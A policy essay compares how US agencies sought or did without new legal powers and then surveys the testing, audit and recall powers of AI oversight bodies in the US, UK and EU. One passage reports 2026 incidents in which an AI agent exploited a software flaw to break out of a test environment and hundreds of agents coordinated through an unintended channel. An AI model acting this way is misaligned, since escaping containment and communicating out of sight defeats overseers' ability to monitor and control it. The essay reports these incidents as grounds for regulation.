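The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American markets in shares, bonds and other securities. Securities exchanges must register with it and follow its rules on matters such as disclosure and conflicts of interest. Securities legally include "investment contracts". Under the Supreme Court's 1946 Howey test, an investment contract exists when people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. The SEC and the crypto industry have disagreed for years over which sales of crypto-assets, such as digital coins and tokens, meet this test.

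In May 2021 Gary Gensler, who had become chair of the SEC that year, told a House committee that crypto exchanges had no market regulator and that "only Congress" could fill the gap. Congress did not pass a law to fill it. By 2023 Gensler was bringing a series of cases under existing law, and he dismissed the industry's demands for clearer rules, saying that companies had ample information to comply (Blockworks).

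In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, for operating without registration. Coinbase listed about 55 crypto-assets around the time of Gensler's testimony and about 254 by March 2023. In a later letter to the court, the SEC (2023) wrote that it had pleaded enough facts to show that at least 13 of these assets were investment contracts.

Three weeks after the suit began, Coinbase (2023) quoted Gensler's testimony in a letter to the court and pointed out that Congress had not acted since. Senator Cynthia Lummis (2023), who supports the industry, cited testimony by Gensler from the same series of House hearings in a brief supporting the company. Coinbase argued that the SEC had reversed its view of its own authority without fair warning. It also relied on the major questions doctrine and the crypto bills then before Congress.

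Judge Katherine Polk Failla (2024), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc.*, rejected these arguments. She wrote that the crypto industry was important but much smaller than the industries in earlier major questions cases. She also reasoned that the SEC was applying an old test to a new kind of investment, as it had done for decades, and that despite the pending bills, it had to enforce existing law until Congress changed it.

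The judge considered Gensler's testimony only when deciding whether Coinbase had received fair notice, and found that other evidence outweighed it. The SEC had warned in a 2017 report that securities law could apply to crypto-assets, and in 2019 it had published a guide to identifying which were securities. Coinbase had published its own guide to the Howey test in 2016 and used the test to screen tokens. The judge concluded that Coinbase could "hardly claim to have lacked notice" that the SEC might sue.

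Gensler's remarks therefore did the SEC little harm before this judge. They were few, and the SEC had published guidance to the contrary over several years. FDA, by contrast, had denied its power over tobacco for 80 years while Congress passed laws on the subject.

The ruling has limited weight as a precedent, though. Failla issued it early in the case, when she had to accept the SEC's factual claims as true, and judges in other crypto cases reached mixed results, as Fortune (2025) reported. The SEC dropped the case in February 2025, soon after the presidency changed, so no appeals court decided how much an agency's testimony should count against it.

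The SEC now interprets its powers more narrowly but still acts under existing law. In March 2026 it published an interpretation of how securities law applies to crypto-assets, joined by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets. In August the SEC proposed rules that would exempt some crypto fundraising from registration and create a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a crypto-asset would not count as part of an investment contract (Skadden's *SEC’s Regulation Crypto Assets Is a Major Step Toward Clarity* (2026)). By then the Senate had left for its recess without advancing the Clarity Act, which would divide oversight of crypto between the two agencies (Dechert).

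The bill then failed a procedural vote in the Senate on September 15, by 49 votes to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026). Opponents thought it was too lenient and objected to giving the CFTC most of the control. Without a statute, crypto regulation can change with each president, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). Gensler's successor can loosen the rules without Congress, and a later chair could tighten them again.

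### FDA's claim over laboratory tests

FDA took a different approach with laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs instead of buying a kit. Hospitals and specialist laboratories use many of them, for example to diagnose genetic diseases. FDA had long held that these tests were medical devices and so within its powers, but it generally chose not to enforce its device rules against them, a policy it called "enforcement discretion".

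Congress considered the VALID Act, which would have given FDA explicit authority over the tests, but left it out of a large spending law in December 2022. FDA then acted under existing law. In May 2024 it issued a rule stating that the tests were devices and phasing out its enforcement discretion over four years.

Two groups of plaintiffs sued over FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests. One, the Association for Molecular Pathology, called the rule "a historically unprecedented power grab", according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Test (LDT) Final Rule*. On March 31, 2025, Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, agreed that FDA lacked the authority it claimed and annulled the whole rule, citing *Loper Bright* (Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025)). He based his decision on the text,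 structure and history of FDA's statute and of a separate law on the quality of clinical laboratories.

The ruling came weeks before laboratories had to meet the rule's first requirements. Levenson (2025) reported that the government chose not to appeal, and FDA removed the rule from its regulations that September.

The bill's failure probably didn't defeat the rule, because a judge could have read the two statutes the same way if Congress had never considered a bill. Timing may have mattered more. FDA issued the rule less than two months before the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, so it had planned the rule under a more favourable standard than the one Jordan applied. FDA might still have lost under the old standard, since Jordan thought the statutes were clear.

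FDA's loss in court in 2025 also gave laboratories much less reason to worry about enforcement. Until then, they had to allow for the chance that FDA would enforce its claim one day, and an untested power can influence firms in the same way as an unused sanction. An agency with a doubtful claim may therefore prefer neither to ask Congress for the power nor to test the claim in court.

### When asking is worth the legal risk

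Let *p* be the chance that the agency wins in court if it never asks Congress for the power. If it does ask, let *q* be the chance that Congress grants the power. Let *r* be the chance that the agency wins in court after Congress has refused. If courts hold a failed request against the agency, *r* is lower than *p*.

An agency that stays silent ends up with the power with probability *p*. If it asks, it can get the power from Congress or, failing that, from a court, so its chance is

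*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*.

Asking is better when this exceeds *p*, which happens when

*q* > (*p* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

Suppose an agency has a 60% chance of winning in court if it stays silent and a 40% chance if it asks Congress for the power and is refused. Then *p* − *r* is 0.2 and 1 − *r* is 0.6, so the agency should ask if Congress is more than one-third likely to agree. The table gives the threshold for this and other invented cases.

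| The agency's position | *p* | *r* | Asking is better if the chance of a grant exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong legal claim | 0.9 | 0.7 | 67% |
| Moderate claim | 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Weak claim | 0.3 | 0.1 | 22% |
| Moderate claim, and courts ignore failed requests | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% |
| No arguable claim | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A failed request lowers the agency's chance of winning by 20 percentage points in each of the first three rows, but the threshold is three times as high for the strong claim as for the weak one, because an agency that would probably win anyway has little to gain from a new statute. The end of Chevron deference may therefore have strengthened the case for asking. If it lowered both of the moderate agency's chances by 20 points, to 40% and 20%, the threshold would fall from 33% to 25%. If judges also became more willing to hold a failed request against the agency, the gap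 between *p* and *r* would widen, which would raise the threshold.

If an agency cannot plausibly argue that it already has a power, asking for that power does not weaken its position in court, so any chance of getting it justifies the request. NHTSA was in roughly this position with the stop order, so legal caution is a poor explanation for why it later stopped asking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, also cannot plausibly argue that it has the power to compel tests.

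The model assumes that a new statute would give the agency every power it already claims to have. In practice, Congress may grant less, and courts may treat the narrower law as a limit, much as the majority did with the tobacco laws. If the statute in the moderate case would be worth only 80% as much as the full claim, the agency should ask only if the chance that Congress grants it is above 50%. If the statute would be worth 60% or less, asking is never better than staying silent.

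The model also assumes that Congress never acts unless the agency asks. If there were a 10% chance that Congress would act anyway, the threshold in the moderate case would rise from 33% to 40%.

A request for new powers could also hurt the agency politically. It alerts opponents and uses up goodwill that the agency may need for its budget, and the agency's leaders may have to defend it against the White House as well as the industry.

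Other omitted considerations favour asking Congress for the power. A win in court can take years and may not last. In the 1970s a federal court ruled that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had power over cigarettes, although the commission had thought it did not. Congress removed the power in 1976 before the commission could use it. A statute is usually harder to undo than a court's reading of an old law or a rule that the next administration can rewrite.

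An agency can also reduce the legal risk by choosing its words carefully. In 1966, the FCC asked Congress for clearer authority over cable television while already regulating it, and still won in court. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets*, current SEC chair Paul Atkins similarly promised continued support for the Clarity Act while proposing rules under existing law. A company would find this position harder to use against the SEC than Gensler's statement that "only Congress" could act.

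## Agencies that kept asking, and one that supervised by consent

NHTSA and the FTC stopped asking for powers that would have been useful in later cases. It is unclear whether they should have kept asking, since some agencies ask for years and get nothing, and Congress sometimes grants a power that the head of an agency has argued against. To judge how much persistence helps, we have to look at agencies that persisted.

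Published accounts also overrepresent disasters, because reporters and congressional committees look into a regulator's missing powers after something has gone wrong, and rarely into the many gaps that never caused trouble. Suppose 100 agencies each lack some power and 10 of them suffer a disaster. If researchers write about all 10 but only 9 of the other 90, readers will find disasters in 10 of 19 cases, or 53%, when the true rate is 10%. Readers would also need to know how often disasters happen at similar agencies that have the power. If that rate is 8%, the power would have prevented only 2 of the 10 disasters.

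Studying persistent agencies doesn't completely remove the bias, because failed requests are harder to find than those that became law and may be recorded only in a line of an old budget.

### FDA's power to order food recalls

Until 2011, FDA could ask companies to recall contaminated food but could order recalls only of infant formula. In 2007, it asked Congress for the power to order recalls of other foods. In a 2010 briefing for Congress, *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products*, Burrows listed spinach, chili and peanut products among the foods that companies had recently recalled voluntarily. Congress granted the power in the Food Safety Modernization Act, which President Obama signed on January 4, 2011 (FDA, *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority*, 2015).

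Before FDA can order a recall, it must find a "reasonable probability" that the food is adulterated, according to Food Safety News' *FDA chasing after voluntary recalls but doesn't often take mandatory route* (2018). It must then give the company a chance to stop selling the food and recall it voluntarily. Food Poisoning Bulletin, a food safety news site, reports that only the head of FDA can issue the order.

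FDA used its mandatory recall authority only three times in eight years, according to Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (2021). The first use was in February 2013, over pet treats contaminated with salmonella, several months after their maker, Kasel, had voluntarily recalled some products (Food Safety News' *FDA Reports Only One Use of Mandatory Recall Authority To Date* (2014)). The second was over OxyElite Pro, a dietary supplement. The third was in 2018, when a company selling kratom, a herbal product, refused to recall supplies contaminated with salmonella.

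Ayres and Braithwaite would expect a well-designed sanction to produce a record like this, but a reluctant agency would produce the same one. Some evidence points to reluctance. The health department's inspector general found six weaknesses in how FDA oversaw voluntary recalls, and said the inspector general's warnings had pushed FDA to make improvements, including in its ability to use the new power. Representative Rosa DeLauro, who has long criticized FDA on food safety, has probably called for more mandatory recalls than the agency has ordered.

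We therefore can't judge how the power changed companies' behaviour from the number of orders, or from the annual reports that the law requires. Those reports count recall orders and companies that did not recall a product after FDA formally invited them to. A company that gave in after one phone call, because it knew an order might follow, would not appear in either count. A better test would compare recalls before and after 2011 by how long companies took to act after FDA first raised a problem.

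### Cybersecurity rules for medical devices

Hackers can attack medical devices that run software, and the maker may be unable to fix a device once a hospital is using it. FDA had published advice on the problem, but companies were free to ignore it. In April 2018, eleven months after the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals, the agency announced a plan to seek more money and authority, SecurityWeek reported.

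FDA wanted to require two things before a device went on sale. Makers would have to design the device so that they could update and patch its software, and supply a "software bill of materials", a list of its software components. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a hospital can check these lists to see which of its machines contain it.

The plan fell just short of a formal request. In the passage quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, FDA promised to consider "potential new premarket authorities", but it also wrote of the authorities "we seek". Congress included device cybersecurity requirements, with the bills of materials, in a large spending law in December 2022 (Medtech Insight's *Software Pre-Certification Program Highlights Needs For Legislative Change, FDA Says*).

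FDA doesn't need to issue an order to use this power. The requirements apply before sale, so they affect every company seeking to market a new device of this kind. A maker that once ignored the advice now risks having no product to sell, a much stronger incentive than the remote chance of a recall order. But such a rule does little for older devices already in hospitals.

The spending law also gave FDA the power to recall cosmetics, but left out the bill on laboratory tests. All three measures concerned the same agency and had the same deadline, so FDA's persistence doesn't explain why the laboratory test bill failed.

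### Requests that failed

FDA also asked more than once for power to recall any drug, but had not received it when the request disappeared from its list. The drug and food problems arose together, and Burrows's 2010 briefing named the blood thinner heparin and children's medicines alongside spinach and peanuts. But the law that followed a few months later gave FDA recall power only over food.

One possible reason is that FDA already had more control over drugs. It approves new drugs before sale and can withdraw that approval, so a drug company has more to lose than a spinach grower by refusing a recall request. If so, Congress gave FDA the recall power where its other powers were weakest. This explanation is weaker for medicines sold without individual approval, such as many over-the-counter products.

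FDA spent five years testing a scheme called precertification before concluding that it lacked the power to carry it out. The pilot programme began in July 2017 and covered software that is itself a medical device, such as an app that analyses heart rhythms. FDA normally reviews the product, but under precertification it would rely partly on its trust in the company that made it, and would collect information throughout the product's life.

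FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. Its final report found that fast-changing software could benefit from a new kind of regulation, which would need a new law (Nelson Mullins' *FDA Concludes Software Pre-Cert Pilot Program, Noting Federal Legislative Action is Needed*). An expert who had warned early on that FDA lacked the legal authority felt vindicated, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

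Even when the full programme needs a new law, a pilot can give the agency something concrete to show Congress. But FDA could have sought that law while the pilot was running. The spending law passed three months after the final report, which left almost no time to add a new system for reviewing software.

### The safety chief who opposed a stronger bill

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees more than 15,000 types of product. By 2007 it had about 420 staff, half as many as in the 1980s, and one full-time toy tester. Its 15 import inspectors covered a market worth $614 billion a year. That autumn, companies recalled more than 13 million toys in two months after tests found lead, in some cases at almost 200 times the legal limit (Labaton (2007), in *Bigger Budget?*).

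ABC News' *Head of Consumer Safety Opposes Plan to Expand Agency* (2007) reported that the Senate was considering a bill to give the commission more power and more than double its funding over seven years. In October the acting chairman, Nancy Nord, wrote two letters urging senators to reject most of it. She opposed higher maximum penalties, easier public reporting of faulty products, protection for whistleblowers, and easier prosecution of executives who wilfully broke the law. Some of her objections matched those of business groups, but she went further than industry on whistleblowers, arguing that protecting them would drain the commission's limited resources.

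Some Democrats called on Nord to resign. She replied that she had objected only to "several unwise proposals" and had never said the commission didn't need more resources, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CPSC Chairman Nord Won't Go Quietly* (2007).

*Testimony of the Honorable Nancy A. Nord* (Nord, 2007) supports part of that defence. In July, Nord had asked the Senate to make it illegal to sell a recalled product, among other changes. In November, she thanked a House committee for including several of her proposals in its bill, such as faster rulemaking and the final say over whether a recall remedy should be a refund, a repair or a replacement. She backed raising the cap on civil penalties more than fivefold. She also asked for two powers that the House bill lacked. One would have let the commission write rules to enforce any of its statutes, and the other would have extended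 an existing requirement that manufacturers certify their products.

Nord wanted more power, but less than the Senate was offering. In August 2008 Congress passed a law that went well beyond her position. It protected whistleblowers, created a public database of complaints and raised the penalty cap about eightfold.

The chance that Congress would protect whistleblowers without a request (*b* in the earlier formula) was evidently high in 2008, even though the head of the agency opposed the protection. Her requests may still have affected the details, because congressional staff had worked with the commission's experts and adopted several of her proposals. An agency that has a draft ready when a scandal breaks can influence what the law contains, even if Congress would have passed some law anyway.

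### How long the grants took

The time between a request and a grant ranged from four months to nearly five years.

| Power | Request | Grant | Time taken | Event before the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's online privacy (FTC) | June 1998 | October 1998 | 4 months | A survey of websites, but no disaster |
| Ban on selling recalled products (CPSC) | July 2007 | August 2008 | 13 months | Recalls of lead-tainted toys |
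| Higher fines for carmakers (NHTSA) | 2014 | December 2015 | 1 to 2 years | Deaths linked to General Motors ignition switches |
| Food recalls (FDA) | 2007 | January 2011 | 3 to 4 years | Contaminated spinach, peanut products and other foods |
| Device cybersecurity (FDA) | April 2018 | December 2022 | 4 years 8 months | No comparable disaster involving devices |
| Recalls of all drugs (FDA) | Repeated by fiscal 2025 | None | Not granted | Contaminated heparin, among others |

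The children's privacy law shows that Congress can act quickly without a disaster, at least when the request is narrow and few people oppose it. The heparin case shows that a serious scare may not be enough. Disasters probably help, but they also make agencies more likely to ask, so a grant that followed a request was not necessarily the result of persistence.

These waits are also short compared with the 13 years between FDA's tobacco rules and the law that gave it power over tobacco. The presidency changed during the waits for new powers over food and over device cybersecurity, so an agency that asked under only one president would have missed both.

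### Five investment banks that agreed to supervision

In 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary supervision scheme to fill a gap in its powers. It asked Congress in 2008 to make such supervision compulsory, and it was still seeking more authority when the scheme ended.

The SEC regulated large investment banks' broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that trade securities for customers and for the bank itself. It had no explicit power over the holding companies that owned them, or over those companies' other subsidiaries. Trouble elsewhere in the group could bring down the broker-dealer.

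Under the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, a broker-dealer could use its own models to calculate its required capital instead of the SEC's standard formula. In return, its holding company agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. The company would report regularly, open its books to inspectors, document its risk controls and calculate its capital under the Basel standards, which bank regulators use internationally. It would also hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured loans.

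The banks agreed because their models were likely to produce lower capital requirements, and because European Union rules could have restricted their European business unless a regulator at home supervised the whole group. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined. The SEC had about 25 staff for the programme and oversaw the banks through regular meetings with their managers. In 2010 the SEC's next chair, Mary Schapiro, described this supervision as more "prudential" than the agency's usual enforcement of rules, meaning it focused on whether a bank was financially sound.

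### The collapse of Bear Stearns

In the week of March 10, 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, was running out of cash. Lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy it that weekend, with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

The SEC's Office of Inspector General investigated the agency's oversight of Bear Stearns at the request of Senator Charles Grassley. Its report, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), found that, by its own figures, Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout. In early March 2008 the bank held as much as $21 billion in liquid assets, more than four times the required $5 billion. The requirements were based on the assumption that a bank could always borrow against good collateral, but that month Bear Stearns could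 not.

The watchdog also found that SEC staff had seen many of the dangers and done little about them. They knew that mortgage securities made up a growing share of the bank's assets and sometimes exceeded its internal limits, and that its mortgage risk managers were short of staff and, at times, expertise. But they did not make the bank reduce its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. The SEC had also approved four of the five banks for the programme before it finished inspecting them.

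In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, accepted the findings and blamed the lack of legal authority. He wrote that "Voluntary regulation does not work" and argued that the banks' freedom to leave whenever they liked reduced the programme's authority in their eyes and made it less effective.

The division that ran the programme disagreed with the watchdog about how much power the division had. The watchdog's outside expert, finance professor Albert Kyle, found no sign that staff had pressed Bear Stearns to raise capital before March 2008. In the watchdog's view, staff had behaved as if they had no mandate to do so while the bank's capital ratio stayed above 10%. The division replied that it had always believed it could make a bank raise capital or shrink. It also complained that Kyle had spent only three hours with its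 staff and relied heavily on their informal notes.

If the division was right, Cox's explanation is incomplete, because his staff had a way to act without the missing statute and didn't use it. Banks also had reason to stay in the programme, since a bank that left would have lost its capital treatment and needed another supervisor to satisfy the Europeans. Cox's explanation also suited him, because it put much of the blame on Congress.

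Still, his point about exit is plausible. If a bank can escape an official's decision by leaving the programme, the official has a reason to avoid confrontation, even if no bank ever threatens to leave. The evidence of staff restraint fits this explanation, but it also fits overconfidence in the bank's models.

### The dispute over leverage

Critics have made the more serious charge that the programme encouraged the banks to borrow too much. Bear Stearns's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital, was about 33 to 1, so a fall of roughly 3% in the value of its assets would have wiped out its capital.

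Lee Pickard, a former head of the same SEC division, blamed the losses at Bear Stearns and other large firms on too little capital and too few limits on debt. An American Banker opinion article, *SEC exemption that fanned crisis remains on the books*, similarly argues that failures under the alternative capital rule helped bring on the 2008 crisis. Critics often say the SEC scrapped a rule that limited broker-dealers' debt to 12 or 15 times their capital.

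The division answered that the banks' broker-dealers had not been using that limit. Since 1975, SEC rules had allowed a different method, based on what customers owed the firm, and most large broker-dealers had chosen it. In July 2009 GAO likewise reported that the banks had faced no explicit limit of this kind before or after the programme began. It also published the ratio of assets to capital at four of the five holding companies.

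| Holding company | 1998 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 34.5 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 28.4 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Merrill Lynch | 30.9 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 31.9 |
| Morgan Stanley | 22.5 | 27.5 | 31.7 | 33.4 |

Three of the four had higher leverage in 1998, long before the programme, than in 2006. This is strong evidence against the claim that the SEC removed a cap which had kept borrowing down.

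The programme may still have contributed to higher leverage, though. Leverage rose at all four banks between 2004 and 2007, and using their own models could have let the broker-dealers take larger positions with the same capital. SEC staff told GAO that the firms generally hadn't done so. Officials at one bank said its leverage had probably risen because of market conditions and business opportunities. The SEC staff and the bank officials both had an interest in giving those answers, and the figures don't show how much the banks would have borrowed without the programme.

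The SEC had also chosen not to limit the holding companies' leverage. Its staff thought a simple ratio treated safe and risky assets alike and would encourage banks to move risks off their balance sheets. The same people might well have made this policy judgement under a compulsory regime.

### Whether compulsory powers would have helped

In July 2008 Cox asked Congress for power to set capital and liquidity standards for investment banks, inspect them and enforce the rules. If a bank's finances weakened, the SEC could then restrict its operations step by step, and eventually make it sell whole lines of business. These escalating measures resembled Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, and a bank could not have escaped them by withdrawing from supervision.

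But regulators with compulsory powers also failed. According to GAO, the Treasury's inspector general found that the Office of Thrift Supervision had given IndyMac, a mortgage lender, satisfactory ratings despite years of concerns, and had acted too late when the lender's capital first appeared to fall below the required level. Cox acknowledged that risk models across American banking had left out a mortgage collapse on the scale of 2008. If Congress had passed a statute in 2004, it would probably have enforced the same standards that Bear Stearns was already meeting.

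The SEC got a good deal of information by consent, and comparing the five banks led four of them to change how they calculated their capital. The programme lacked a demanding standard and officials willing to impose it on a profitable bank. A statute would have supplied these only if Congress had written the standard into the law or the SEC's leaders had been readier to act.

In September 2008, before Congress could decide, Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch agreed to a sale to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* pointed out that the programme had no independent investment banks left to supervise by the time Cox announced its end.

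## Which AI oversight bodies can test, audit or recall

The American and British governments oversee frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, much as the SEC supervised its five investment banks. Developers voluntarily let officials test their models and are free to stop. European Union law, by contrast, lets officials demand documents, evaluate a model and order its developer to withdraw it. California requires developers to publish and report certain information, but no state body can test a model without the developer's consent. The table shows who held which powers in December 2026.

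| Body | Demand information | Test models | Audit | Stop a release | Recall | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | By agreement only | By agreement only | No | No | No | No |
| AI Security Institute, AISI (United Kingdom) | By agreement only | By agreement only | No | No | No | No |
| AI Office (European Union) | Yes | Yes | Partly, through documents and access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
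| Office of Emergency Services and attorney general (California) | Partly, through reports the law specifies | No | No | No | No | Yes, through the attorney general |

Testing powers matter most before a model is released, because an unreleased model usually exists only on its developer's computers. Anyone can pay to use a model on sale, much as FDA could get Claire's make-up from a shop.

A recall also depends on how the developer supplies the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way, because its developer has published the files needed to run it and other people keep their copies. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" as a separate gap in British policy.

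### Testing by agreement in the United States

The Biden administration created CAISI, under another name, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The office has voluntary testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed later.

CAISI is small but has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, a news site that covers AI policy. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. CAISI has about $15 million this year: $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. No statute sets out its duties, and neither AI companies nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings.

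During 2026 the administration further limited CAISI's influence. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. In May the Department of Commerce deleted the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. That month the government also imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision.

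A public warning can put pressure on a company even when the regulator cannot order a recall, as it did on Claire's, so the ban on publishing may matter more than it seems. CAISI can still tell a developer privately what it has found, but if the developer releases the model anyway, customers have no way of learning that government testers objected.

The administration wants some testing. In early August, it settled the details of voluntary tests of how well AI models can hack, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). CBS News reported in September that the White House had still not released the testing framework (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

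By November the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which described concerns about the center's independence. Closer ties to the White House could give the center's findings more weight when the president's advisers decide what to do about a model, but could also make it harder for the center to report something those advisers don't want to hear.

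CAISI also needs White House clearance to formally ask Congress for compulsory testing, so its public requests, or lack of them, reveal little about what its staff want.

### Britain's promise of binding rules

Britain's voluntary arrangement dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. In 2024 the Commons science and technology committee was worried by press reports that the AI Safety Institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, according to Computer Weekly. Its chair wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if any regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

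Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In its reply to the committee, the new government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on proposals, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, basing the institute's role on an act of Parliament rather than only on a minister's decision.

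The promised binding rules would have placed duties on developers, while the promised statutory footing was meant to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role". The institute might therefore have become more permanent without gaining any power to compel a test. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, described a bill in preparation to address frontier AI's risks to public safety, but the government postponed it, so nobody knows how far the rules would have gone.

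AISI itself neither made nor dropped this request. The institute is part of the government, and ministers decide which bills to put before Parliament. Bills they don't support rarely pass. An American agency may ask Congress for powers for years and be refused, whereas a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons and gets most of the powers it seeks.

In the formula from the start, *a* (the chance of getting the power if the government asks) was therefore probably high in Britain, and *b* (the chance if it doesn't) close to zero. Suppose they were 90% and 5%, and that officials would use the power in time in half of all cases. Asking would then prevent (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.5, or about 43%, of the failures, compared with 10% in the earlier American example. The numbers are invented, but they show why dropping a request can do more harm in Britain than in the United States.

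### Why ministers let the promise lapse

In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), replying for the technology department in *AI Security Institute*, did not say yes or no. Clark wrote that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing expert regulators, and that well-designed regulation could help people develop and adopt AI quickly and safely. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, did not include the promised bill. Like the US Department of Transportation, the government dropped its request without saying so.

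Regulating AI where people use it makes sense for many products, because a medical regulator, for example, knows much more than a general AI agency about software that reads scans. The Tony Blair Institute agreed that the approach was adaptable, but warned that many regulators lacked the money, powers or technical expertise to carry it out. It thought frontier models might need more central oversight.

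The argument is much weaker for hazards that arise before anyone uses a model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reported incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through an unintended channel. All the incidents began in testing or development environments, according to *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). A hospital or energy regulator would have had no reason to monitor those environments.

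Ministers also had a practical reason for caution, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could keep a dangerous model off its market, but British businesses would then lose access to it. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a comment piece in UnHerd, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

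Smith takes these figures as a warning against regulation. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The four-point difference from the EU is a better guide to the effect AI rules might have, though other differences between the EU and Britain might also delay a release.

### A second attempt through a cyber bill

The incidents reopened the question of powers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on September 4 that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. In a more cautious statement three days later, Narayan promised to consider whether protections for autonomous AI "should be clarified or strengthened" through cybersecurity standards, a code of practice or technical guidance. The statement also announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and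 biological threats and one on responding to incidents involving agents, but did not promise an AI bill or new powers for AISI.

Peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). A week later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

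By October 12 the government was using firmer language. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and power companies from cyberattacks.

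Accounts of the amendment differ widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with further rules and a consultation to follow. Smith believes it would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refuse. On this reading, the developer of a model used by an energy company could fall under the bill as a critical supplier, even if it was based abroad.

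If Smith is right, ministers are seeking testing and audit powers that go well beyond putting AISI on a statutory footing. They are doing so in a bill about something else and, as Smith complains, at the last stage when Parliament can make substantial changes. That is a good reason for more debate, but it doesn't show that the powers are unnecessary.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report three weeks after the government tabled the amendment, but still listed the lack of legal powers to access models, and to restrict or halt their deployment, among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. The committee may have judged the amendment too narrow, or it may have counted only laws already in force. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on November 24, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's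 *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A government can revive a dropped request in another form, but this amendment came about 27 months after Labour's election, and frontier models had become much more capable by then.

### What AISI has done without legal powers

AISI has nevertheless become one of the most useful AI testing bodies in the world. Transformer reported that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. In May 2026 AISI also published tests showing that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. In October, after working with developers and the US government, it was evaluating the latest generation of models.

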